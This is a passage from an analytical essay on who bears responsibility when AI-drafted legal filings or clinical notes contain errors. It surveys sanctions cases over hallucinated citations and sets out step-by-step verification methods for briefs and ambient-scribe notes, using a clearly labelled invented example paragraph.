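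Even then, Article 14 will not cover many of the tools discussed here. The list of high-risk uses includes software that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not software that helps a law firm write a brief. An ambient scribe that only drafts notes may also fall outside Article 14, depending on whether it counts as a medical device.

### How courts divide the blame

American judges usually treat the signature as enough for a violation, then look at each person's conduct to decide on a penalty. For example, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 order, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief containing invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but did not sanction the third, local counsel, who said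 he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

Local counsel fared worse in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided in Mississippi in June and described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026). Out-of-state lawyers on both sides had filed briefs citing nonexistent cases, and local lawyers' names were on both sides' briefs. The plaintiff's local counsel had discussed the drafts with her out-of-state colleague but never checked the citations. She did not use AI and had not known that he did. After the errors came out, she reviewed every filing in the case and reported herself to the state bar. Judge Sharion Aycock found that she had been careless but had not acted in bad faith. The judge still sanctioned her because the court's local rules make the resident lawyer responsible for the conduct of the case.

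Time may partly explain the different outcomes. The Mississippi lawyer saw drafts and discussed them before filing, while the Delaware lawyer said he had little chance to read anything. But late delivery is a weak defence, since a lawyer who has had no time to read a brief can decline to sign it.

When a senior lawyer passes unchecked work to someone else, judges scrutinize the senior lawyer's conduct. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), a New York lawyer asked local co-counsel to sign and file a memorandum prepared under her supervision, although she had not read the cases in it. After the judge's staff found hallucinations, she fired a new lawyer who had used AI on the memorandum. Judge Mark Kearney criticised her for not explaining her own failure and for not treating the mistake as a lesson. He ordered one of the two lawyers to pay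 $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

A supervisor can also be liable for another lawyer's filing. In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California sanctioned a Fresno lawyer primarily for failing to oversee a colleague who had submitted invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes this as apparently rare. Judges much more commonly begin with the lawyers named on the document. In a case involving the company Lexos, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five of the company's lawyers had violated Rule 11 by signing, then released one of them from further sanctions.

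People who sign documents have not been able to shift the blame to the assistants who prepared them. In the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, a lawyer filed a brief that a non-lawyer had prepared. It included AI-written summaries of eight agency decisions. Most of the summaries were inaccurate, and one of the decisions did not exist. Legal Newsline's *Pennsylvania lawyer dodges fine despite AI blunder* reports that two judges reprimanded him. The third, Jane Roth, wanted a financial penalty, partly because he had attacked the government's lawyers when they pointed out the errors. She argued that courts have always expected lawyers to verify what they file, so he needed no special warning about AI.

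Krebs (2026) reports in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* that the Delaware Court of Chancery fined the partner in *Leiske* $2,500 but did not penalise his firm, Richards Layton & Finger. The court's rules hold a firm responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. According to Legal 500, the firm avoided a penalty because it had a clear AI policy.

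Some judges give a warning and sanction no one. Choe-Groves (2026), the judge in another Delaware federal case, accepted in August that a lawyer understood how serious it was to file AI-drafted arguments without proper review, and declined to sanction him. Because sanctions depend so much on the individual judge, a firm can't predict which of several signers will be sanctioned for a missed error. Each signer should check the whole filing, or agree in writing with the others on who checks what and see the results before signing.

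### *Dec v. Mullin* and the opposing lawyers

An opponent who reads a brief closely may find errors that its own lawyers missed. In March 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, raised the question of whether opponents should do this. In the case, *Dec v. Mullin* (opinion on FindLaw), a Polish woman living in the United States was challenging the government's refusal of an immigration waiver. Her lawyer's brief cited two nonexistent cases and an invented quotation. The lawyer denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from an older brief, which she could not find.

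The judges admonished her publicly but imposed no further sanction. She had apologised and accepted responsibility, the errors were few, and they mainly supported a legal standard that nobody disputed. The government's lawyers had also failed to catch the errors, which the judges said gave them pause "to a lesser degree".

That remark probably does not create a new duty. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, note that it may be dicta, a comment that was not needed for the decision and does not bind later courts. They doubt that Rule 11 would support sanctions against a lawyer for missing an opponent's invented cases, unless the lawyer repeated those cases in a signed response.

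Lawyers who miss or don't report an opponent's invented citations can still hurt their client's position or draw criticism from the judge. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California case in which the judges found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the winning side its legal fees because its lawyers had not reported the invented citations. In a later California dispute over custody of a dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter, and the other copied them into a proposed order that the trial judge adopted. The copying lawyer's client then appealed over the fake cases. The appeal judges agreed that the trial judge had been wrong to rely on them but held that the client had forfeited the objection. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, the Minnesota judge called it troubling that the other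 side's lawyer had not looked up the false citations and said lawyers should do a basic cite-check of an opponent's cases. The judge did not sanction him because he had not cited any false cases himself.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be a slippery slope. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, replied in effect that lawyers already have to read the other side's cases to answer them. She is right about the cases that matter to the argument, but the false citations in *Dec* supported an undisputed point, and a sensible opponent with limited time might well skip those. A quick search to confirm that every cited case exists would catch this sort of error.

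The best outcome is for an opponent to raise the problem early. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) mentions a New York bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings*, in which opposing lawyers noticed hallucinated citations and told the other side, which then reported its own errors to the judge. No firm should count on this when planning its review, and clinical notes and internal accounts have no opponent to catch errors.

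### The case for and against blaming the signer

The person who signs often controls neither the workload nor the software. A hospital may choose the ambient scribe and fill the appointment list, then ask each doctor to sign the notes. A law firm may buy a drafting tool and expect each associate to handle more cases with it. It is not obvious that the signer should then be liable for any errors they miss.

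One reason to hold signers liable is that they are the last people who can stop the document. *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) discusses *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, in which a lawyer argued that he had rushed because his time to object was running out. The judge answered that the court would readily have granted an extension if he had asked. Liability also makes clear who has to check the text. If a partner, an associate and a paralegal share the duty without dividing it, each may assume that another has done the work. A patient or a judge who relies on the text can't inspect the organisation's workflow, so the signature has to mean that someone has read it.

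The objection is that this assumes the signer can refuse to sign. A senior partner can postpone a filing, but a new associate may fear losing their job for doing so, and a doctor with a full waiting room can't put off seeing patients. Threatening overloaded signers doesn't give them more time to review. The organisation keeps the money it saves through faster drafting, while the employee bears the risk of the errors.

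The court record contains hints of this problem but no clear example of a careful reviewer who ran out of time. The lawyer in *Dec* mentioned that her firm had greatly expanded its caseload as immigration enforcement in Chicago increased, but she had copied citations from an old brief without checking them, which is easy to avoid. The government lawyer who redrafted his lost brief with AI had many deadlines at once, but the judge found that he had intentionally submitted false material and had not been candid about it. There may be many careful reviewers who run out of time, especially in medicine, but an overworked employee has little reason to describe an employer's staffing in a public apology to a judge.

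Another difficulty, suggested by *Leiske*, is that sparing a firm with a clear AI policy rewards firms for adopting one, which is useful only if the policy changes what people do. A policy is easy to write, and a firm could tell its lawyers to verify every citation without giving them enough time to do it. Judges who want to reward real safeguards should ask how much time the firm allowed for review and whether anyone checked that it was done.

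The signer and the organisation should both be held responsible, but for different things. The signer should answer for approving a text unread, or for signing when they could have refused. The organisation should answer for the choice of tool, the training and the number of drafts per reviewer. Much of the law needed for this already exists. Rule 11 allows sanctions against anyone responsible for a violation and normally makes the firm jointly liable. FINRA supervises firms as well as individuals, and Article 26 will require organisations to support their overseers.

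To treat a signer fairly, a judge or regulator needs to know the conditions the signer worked under. An organisation should therefore record who chose the tool, how many drafts each reviewer received, how many hours they had and whether they asked for more time. A reviewer who can't finish should say so in writing and leave the draft unsigned, and the organisation should say beforehand that it won't punish anyone for this.

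## Checking a legal filing

A reviewer needs a method as well as enough time, because a brief drafted with AI may contain invented cases, altered quotations and false facts, and no single search finds all of them. The traditional cite-check covers the legal authorities. The procedure below adds a check of the facts and a way to make sure the court receives the text the reviewer checked.

| Step | What it catches | What can get through if the reviewer skips it |
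|---|---|---|
| 1. List every authority, quotation and factual statement | Items nobody had planned to check | An invented case in a footnote |
| 2. Find each authority in a legal database by its citation | Invented cases | A false citation attached to the name of a real case |
| 3. Confirm the court, date and parties | Real cases with wrong details | A ruling from another state presented as binding |
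| 4. Compare quotations word for word | Invented or altered quotations | A quotation that has lost the word "not" |
| 5. Read the passage | Cases that do not support the point | An argument that the judges described and then rejected |
| 6. Check that the case is still good law | Overturned decisions | A correctly quoted rule that a higher court has reversed |
| 7. Trace each fact to the trial record | Invented or distorted evidence | Testimony that no witness gave |
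| 8. Freeze the checked version | Later edits and mixed-up drafts | An earlier draft with its errors intact |

The quick searches come first, so that the reviewer doesn't waste time hunting for a quotation in a case that does not exist.

### The eight steps on one paragraph

The following paragraph from an imaginary brief contains deliberate errors, including false statements about real decisions. The brief is for Ms. Ortega, a lawyer who faces a penalty for filing a document that contained false citations. A freelance lawyer had written the document for her.

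> **Invented example, do not cite.** A lawyer may rely on citations that a colleague supplied. *Harmon v. Delacroix Shipping*, 731 F.4th 1188 (5th Cir. 2024). Lawyers "must check a fair sample of citations to make sure the cases exist." *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (Cal. 2025). Judges do not punish a lawyer when a freelancer wrote the brief. *Dehghani v. Castro* (D.N.M. 2025). Ms. Ortega checked eleven of the fourteen citations before filing. (Tr. 42.)

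The last two case citations are shortened. A real brief would also give a volume and page or a docket number.

The reviewer first lists the three cases with the point each should support, the quotation, and the statement about what Ms. Ortega did. Every item goes on the list, however reliable the tool has seemed. In 2023, a Colorado lawyer in his first three months of civil practice confirmed several of ChatGPT's answers, decided the tool was generally accurate, and put its case citations into a motion without looking them up. He discovered the problem on the morning of a hearing, while preparing to argue from the cases. His affidavit appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Affidavit in the Colorado AI-Hallucinated Precedent Case* (2023).

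An American case citation gives the volume and page where a decision is printed. The one for *Harmon* gives page 1188 of volume 731 of the *Federal Reporter*'s fourth series, which prints decisions of federal appeals courts. The reviewer enters those numbers in a legal database such as Westlaw or Lexis, then searches for the case name. Neither search finds *Harmon*, so the reviewer has to remove the citation, and the sentence too unless new research supports it. Automated citation checkers can speed up this lookup, but asking a chatbot can't replace it, as the three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher* showed.

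Searching for the case name alone is risky because a model may attach a false citation to the name of a real case. In *Schlichter*, a California lawyer cited four cases that had the names of genuine decisions, but the volume and page numbers were completely wrong and the genuine decisions did not support his points, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors* (2025). In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a libel case in federal court in Colorado, the defence cited *Perkins v. Fed. Fruit & Produce Co.* as a 2019 appeals court decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in Defense Filing in Coomer v. Lindell* (2025) reports that no such decision exists, and that a 2013 trial court decision with the same name does not support the defence's point.

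A reviewer can't repair a false citation by swapping in the real case with the same name. The lawyer in *Dehghani* tried something similar when he gave the court "corrected" citations to the real cases he thought closest to the nonexistent ones.

The reviewer then checks the details of each remaining case against the database. "Cal." in the example stands for the Supreme Court of California, but the California Court of Appeal, a lower court, decided *Schlichter*. Such an error can make a decision look more authoritative than it is. The *Coomer* brief attributed a Kentucky federal court's decision to the federal court in Colorado. It also misstated whether some cases came from the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court that Colorado's federal trial judges must follow.

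The reviewer checks a quotation by searching the opinion for a few of its words and comparing the matching sentence with the brief. The judges in *Schlichter* wrote, quoting an earlier decision, that lawyers "must check every citation to make sure the case exists". The draft replaces "every citation" with "a fair sample", which reverses the rule on the one point that matters to Ms. Ortega. Removing the quotation marks would not fix this, because the sentence would still misstate the rule.

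*Dehghani* passes the first four steps. It is a real case, the court and year are right, and the draft doesn't quote it, so the reviewer has to read it to find the problem. The lawyer in the case had no time to write a brief, so he bought one from a freelancer through a company called LAWCLERK and filed it without reading the cases it cited. A magistrate judge fined him $1,500 and imposed several other sanctions. The district judge upheld the only one he challenged, an order to report himself to two state bars, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025). So the judges did what the draft says judges do not do. In a longer opinion, the reviewer should read enough around the cited passage to tell whether the judges are giving their own view, describing an argument they go on to reject, or dissenting.

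Next, the reviewer runs the remaining cases through a citator, a database tool that lists later decisions citing a case and flags any that overturned it. A flag may concern a different issue in the case, so the reviewer has to read the later decision before deciding whether the case can still be cited. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that Charlotin's database lists reliance on overturned cases as a separate type of error. In the example, only *Schlichter* still needs this check, and it hurts Ms. Ortega once it is quoted correctly.

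"Tr. 42" refers to page 42 of the hearing transcript. Suppose Ms. Ortega says on that page that she checked eleven citations after the judge questioned them. The draft has the right number and page but wrongly places the check before the filing. A reviewer who only searched the transcript for "eleven" would approve the sentence.

None of the paragraph can be kept. An honest replacement would concede that Ms. Ortega should have checked every citation and would ask for a lighter penalty, citing new authorities that the reviewer checks in the same way. When the brief is final, the reviewer freezes it by recording the file's hash and notes who checked each item and against which source. Freezing doesn't find errors, but it prevents the mix-up that the lawyer in *JMOR Properties* described. It also rules out the suggestion that the lawyer in *Coomer* made to the judge, that the faulty document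 was a "draft pleading".

None of these steps finds an omission, so a lawyer who knows the field should search separately for the strongest decisions against the client.

### Why misrepresentations take longer to find

Fake cases make up just over half of the errors in LawDistrict's count of decided cases, and misrepresentations make up most of the rest. Charlotin told Michigan Public (2025) that real cases cited for points they don't support are harder to spot than fake cases or fake quotations.

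A reviewer can find such errors only by reading the opinion. If the case supports the brief, the reviewer can stop at the supporting passage, but if it doesn't, they may have to read the whole opinion to be sure. Drafters can shorten this work by citing the exact page for every point.

Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and each takes one minute to look up and ten minutes to read the relevant parts. Looking them all up would take half an hour, while the reading would take five hours. A reviewer who runs short of time will be tempted to do only the lookups.

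Thomson Reuters' *From 'trust but verify' to 'do not trust until verified'* says that manually verifying every AI-generated assertion at scale is unrealistic. Thomson Reuters sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but five hours of checking is a lot for a routine motion. The better way to save time is to cite fewer cases. Many briefs cite three decisions for a point that one would settle, and each extra citation needs the same check.

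Different kinds of error often occur together. The judge in *Coomer* found nearly thirty defective citations in a single filing, including misquotations, misstated legal principles, cases attributed to the wrong court and cases that didn't exist. As in *Lacey*, one bad citation was a reason to recheck the whole document.

Misrepresentations can also persist after invented cases are discovered. Deborah Leslie, a prosecutor in Georgia, submitted a brief in a murder case that cited nonexistent cases and cases that didn't match her arguments. The trial court relied on the brief to deny the defendant a new trial. When the defendant appealed, Leslie again cited cases that didn't match her arguments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The Georgia Supreme Court noted the incorrect filings at oral argument in March 2026, as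 ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports. In May, the Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's failed review

Sullivan & Cromwell already had an AI policy and a citation review when it filed a motion containing AI hallucinations in *In re Prince Global Holdings*. On 9 April 2026, the firm asked a New York bankruptcy court for emergency relief on behalf of the group's liquidators. An opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors in the motion. Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, learned of them a week later, telephoned Boies Schiller to apologise and wrote to the judge on 18 April.

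The New York Times counted around three dozen errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) attached a list of corrections to the letter. It has 42 entries, half for the motion and half for related filings, and some entries contain several corrections. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that many of the changes fix page references or misdescribed rulings, while others replace or remove authorities that appear to be hallucinated.

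Steps 2 to 4 would have exposed many of these errors. For example, the motion attributed the words "on an ex parte basis" (without hearing the other side) to a section of the Bankruptcy Code, and the correction deletes them. Another entry changes the volume, page and year in the citation to *Soundview Elite*. A third replaces a quotation about defendants who had "obscured the disposition of estate assets" with the milder phrase "cause for concern".

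The firm's policy required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and the firm tracked completion. It trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check all AI output independently. Dietderich wrote that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the policy. The firm's separate citation review then missed the AI errors, along with others that seemed to come at least partly from manual mistakes.

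The letter does not name the AI program, as Carrier Management (2026) points out. It also doesn't explain who used the program, why they ignored the policy, or who reviewed the citations and how. It doesn't separate the motion's AI errors from its manual ones. The firm said it did not believe the errors in the other filings came from AI. Most of those errors are wrong paragraph numbers and similar slips, but one entry corrects the subtitles of two human rights reports, which is harder to explain as a typing mistake.

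Above the Law (2026) interprets the letter's "manual review" as a junior lawyer printing the cases and checking them meticulously, then a mid-level lawyer doing the same. If two people had checked the final motion this way, they probably wouldn't both have missed a quotation that isn't in the statute. Perhaps the reviewers skipped the work because of the emergency, or confirmed only that the cases existed, or someone added AI text after they had finished. The remedy would be more time in the first case, clearer instructions in the second, and freezing the text before review in the third, but other firms can't tell from the letter which one applies.

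A firm can at least require the completed checklist before a partner signs the filing. Unlike a general instruction to verify everything, the checklist gives the partner something to inspect.

Few of the lawyers in these cases could have arranged a double check like the one Above the Law describes. Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that half the firms were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. A solo lawyer can still work through the list in a separate sitting, with the database open.

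### Stephen Aarons and the invented witnesses

A perfect cite-check would have missed most of the errors in a brief that Stephen Aarons filed in New Mexico. Aarons, a defence lawyer with more than 40 years' experience, was appealing his client's murder conviction in *State v. Sandoval*. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. At a hearing in August 2026, he told the state's Supreme Court that he had presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary". The court held him in contempt on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*.

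Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) recounts from the order that Aarons's brief contained testimony from four people who did not exist, two of them police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's decisions. One of the three supposedly testified that the defendant, Aarons's client, had threatened him, which could hurt the client's case.

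A cite-check could have caught the two misrepresented decisions if the checker had read them. It would not have caught the witnesses, because legal databases index judgments, not the people who testified at a particular trial. Aarons admitted that he had not checked the facts or the legal authorities. *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026) quotes him telling the justices, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings."

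The court fined Aarons $5,000, referred him to the disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before the court until any disciplinary proceedings end. It also struck all the briefs in the appeal and appointed the public defender's office to represent his client, who was serving a life sentence and had to wait for new briefs. Aarons had not told his client about the false statements.

Aarons called it an honest mistake. He told the court he had recently taken courses on AI, according to Internet for Lawyers' *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper 'Supervision' of Generative AI Output*. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had compulsory training too, so a firm should not count training as a check.

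To check the facts of an appeal, the reviewer first lists every witness the brief names and compares the list with the index of witnesses in the trial transcript. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed all four invented people. For each statement about the evidence, the reviewer then reads both the question and the answer on the cited page, to catch false testimony attributed to a real witness. The reviewer sends any factual sentence without a page reference back to the drafter.

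This check needs the official transcript or the recording of the trial. A computer-generated transcript like the one Aarons used may contain errors, and a summary that matches it will repeat them.

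## Checking a clinical note or a reply to a patient

An ambient scribe writes its note from a computer-generated transcript of the consultation. The clinician who signs the note often has less to check it against than a lawyer does, because no database records what a patient said in the consulting room.

### How a draft reaches the record

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes five steps in producing a clinical note from a conversation. A microphone picks up the conversation. Speech recognition software turns it into a transcript that labels the speakers. A language model, sometimes with access to the patient's existing record, writes a draft note. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text goes into the electronic record. In one comparison of products, a draft appeared about a minute after a 15-minute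 visit, and with most products the clinician had to copy and paste it into the record.

The transcript can contain errors as well as the note. In a test on orthodontic records read aloud, one speech recogniser changed "at least 16 hours a day" to "at least ten minutes" in an instruction to wear a facemask. Recognisers also often mishear or drop short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be the patient's only yes or no. If the transcript is wrong, an accurate summary of it will be wrong too, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

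The clinician has up to four things to check a draft against:

- Memory is always available, and it is the only source for what the clinician saw or felt but did not say aloud. It fades quickly, so Family Practice Notebook, an online reference for family doctors, advises reviewing notes on the same day.
- The transcript is quick to search for a drug name or a number, but it contains the recogniser's mistakes.
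- The audio is the best evidence of what people said. Playing all of it takes as long as the visit did, so a clinician will usually replay only the doubtful passages.
- The existing chart shows the patient's identity, known allergies, current medicines and earlier results. It cannot show what happened today, and it may be out of date.

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advises that organisations should typically delete the transcript and audio once there is a verified summary, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). They may keep recordings for a clear reason, such as monitoring the tool's performance. Clinicians therefore have to finish checking before the deletion, and an organisation that wants to measure errors later should keep a random sample of recordings.

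### A checking order

The checks below start with facts that are quick to verify and dangerous to get wrong. The examples are errors that Fox, Markham and colleagues found in notes from three commercial scribes (*One note in three*, 2026).

1. Identity. Confirm that the right patient's record is open, then compare the name, age and sex in the draft with it. One scribe described a man who gave his name as John Smith as a 32-year-old woman. When another patient's name was inaudible, the same scribe supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.
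2. Allergies. Compare the draft with the chart and with the patient's answer today. If nobody asked, the note should not claim that the patient has no allergies. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
3. Medicines and doses. Check the name, strength, number of tablets and frequency of each medicine, and whether the patient is starting, continuing or stopping it. One doctor advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose. Another note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. A third turned the skin cream Cetraben into cetirizine, an antihistamine.
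4. Examination findings. Delete any finding that nobody made. Two of the three scribes recorded examinations after telephone calls. During one call the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point and could not, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the rash. A patient's description of a rash belongs in the history. The clinician also has to add findings they did not speak aloud, which is why the AAFP, the American association of family doctors, advises narrating the examination for the scribe.
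5. Diagnosis and plan. Confirm that the note contains the diagnosis the patient heard, then ask of each item in the plan whether someone has done it, ordered it or only discussed it. One note recorded a heart tracing as performed when reception still had to arrange it, and another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. Changes of mind need care too. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, and two scribes recorded the thumb splint as treatment given.
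6. What was said and is missing. Go back to the conversation and look for each important point in the draft.

The sixth check comes last because it takes the most effort. It needs time set aside for it because a clinician who does the first five perfectly can still sign a note that leaves out the patient's most worrying symptom.

### Why omissions are hard to see

For the first five checks, the clinician checks whether the words on the screen are true. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, points out that clinicians can spot an addition or a wrong statement by recognition alone but must rely on recall to spot an omission. Recall is harder when the clinician has seen several other patients since the visit.

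That observation comes from a test at MedStar Health, an American hospital group. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a resident, a doctor in training, read the doctor's, while an AI scribe listened. Two residents read each script for each of two products, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then checked the notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 55 of one product's 66 errors and 33 of the other's 61. One note, for example, omitted which ear a finding was in. The residents had just read the conversation aloud, so they were probably better placed to notice gaps than a doctor at the end of a clinic. But 11 scripts read by stand-ins are too few and too tidy to predict the error rate in practice.

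An omission can also affect work done after the visit. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a letter that was not peer reviewed, gives the example of a draft that leaves out breathlessness. The next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. Other staff may then copy the note forward, summarise it in a referral, take billing codes from it or feed it to another AI tool, with no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

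To help catch omissions, the clinician can write a few notes before opening the draft on why the patient came, which serious symptoms the patient reported or denied, what they decided together, and what should bring the patient back sooner. The clinician then looks for each item in the draft. Someone who reads the draft first can easily assume it includes everything important, which is a form of automation bias. If the transcript still exists, a staff member can also go through it from the start and tick off each clinical fact that appears in the draft.

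Each fact should also be where the next reader will look for it. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason to seek urgent help. The scribe attached it to the instruction to book a routine appointment, so a search for "weight gain" would have found the phrase even though the warning to seek urgent help was lost.

### Replies to patients

The source record for a drafted reply to a patient's message is the chart, read together with the message, since there is usually no recording. The same order works with some changes, as an imaginary example shows.

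A patient writes that her knee still hurts and asks whether she can keep taking ibuprofen. In her last line, she mentions that she has felt dizzy since starting her new tablets. An AI model drafts a reply telling her that ibuprofen is fine because last month's kidney test was normal, and that the clinic has referred her to physiotherapy.

The clinician first confirms that the chart belongs to the right patient and checks who wrote the message, since a daughter or carer may be using the account. The chart lists no allergy to ibuprofen, but it does list a stomach ulcer three years ago and a blood pressure drug started two weeks ago, both of which could make ibuprofen unsafe for her. The clinician checks test results and their dates instead of examination findings. The kidney test was indeed normal, but it was done 14 months ago. To check the plan, the clinician searches the system for the referral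 promised in the draft and finds that nobody has arranged it.

The last check reveals the most urgent problem, which is that the draft does not address the dizziness. A clinician who reads only the draft would take it for a courteous and complete answer to a question about ibuprofen. The clinician should therefore read the patient's message first and count its questions and symptoms. Here the right response is probably a same-day telephone call. Doctors can miss such errors. In a separate 2025 simulation by Biro and other researchers, they missed some of the errors planted in drafted replies.

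A chart is less reliable to check against than a court's reported judgment, because it changes and may be wrong. The patient may have stopped a drug that is still on the medication list. The chart may also contain an earlier scribe's error. Sorin and Klang warn that a wrong dose in one note can pass into the next medication list. If the message contradicts the chart, the clinician should ask the patient before relying on either.

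### The August 2026 census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient. In 57 of them, British clinicians saw actors, and another 45 were simulated American visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C were given replayed audio, while Scribe A was given the transcript and produced two notes per consultation in different formats.

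A language model then compared each note with its transcript 12 times. It looked for one kind of error in each of 11 passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 findings, which amount to roughly 265 distinct errors because several passes could find the same one. At least one upheld finding remained in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

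The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. Another 93 were invented names or sexes, and 53 were diagnoses that the clinician stated but Scribe A left out. In 44 findings, a scribe turned a phrase such as "yesterday" into a calendar date. Invented examinations made up 42 findings, from ten remote consultations. Fox and colleagues give no rate for these because they do not know how many of the other consultations took place by telephone. Under a broader classification, 33.5% of the findings were wrong statements, 29.3% were additions and 23.1% were omissions. The rest were misplaced text or did not fit the classification.

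The test conditions explain some of these errors. No product had a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the name and sex, and the scribes could only work out the date of "yesterday" from the day of the test. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The share also depended on the consultations used, at 43.4% for the British recordings and 13.5% for ten consultations written by an author who did not know about the planted details. The census included no clinician-written notes of the same consultations, so it cannot show whether scribes make more errors than doctors.

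Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which items the models had rejected. The first, a physician and one of the study's authors, reviewed 21 of the findings mixed with nine candidates that the models had rated important but rejected. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 findings. The second clinician, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12 findings in a separate sample. But the two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. The models may have been too strict, in which case the true number of errors is higher. Clinicians may also tend to agree with whatever a checker flags, since these two rejected only one of 46 items. The samples are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In a separate session, the physician reviewed ten omissions that the models had rejected, judged eight of the rejections fair and abstained on two.

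Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. They used none of its products in the study. They published their prompts and findings, but the scribes' terms of service did not allow them to publish the notes.

### The same notes under another instruction

The models that tried to refute the candidate errors had a strict instruction to reject a candidate if they could defend the note at all, or if they were in doubt. To see how much this mattered, Fox and colleagues gave one of the models a lenient instruction for 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. The model had to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the passage corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. This instruction was more lenient toward the candidate errors, so it held the scribe to a harsher standard. The model, the notes and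 the transcripts stayed the same.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same 115 notes have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the reviewer's instruction. Under the lenient instruction, the model upheld everything the strict panel had upheld, plus 889 more candidates. For example, the strict panel upheld only 4.3% of the candidates about text under the wrong heading, because the text was still factually correct. The lenient reviewer upheld 88.5% of them, because a careful colleague would move the text. Neither figure is the true error rate, because the rate depends on what counts as an error.

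A published error rate is therefore of little use without the standard used to count errors. If one vendor advertises 5% and another 30%, the second may have looked harder. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. The mix of errors changes too. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in earlier audits, including Biro's, but 23.1% in the census. The strict panel upheld only 6.1% of the omissions that the first model flagged, compared with 24.6% of the fabrications, so the low share is weak evidence of how often these scribes leave things out.

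The hallucination rate also depends on the unit counted, as it did for the legal research systems. O'Kane and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences. If the errors are independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

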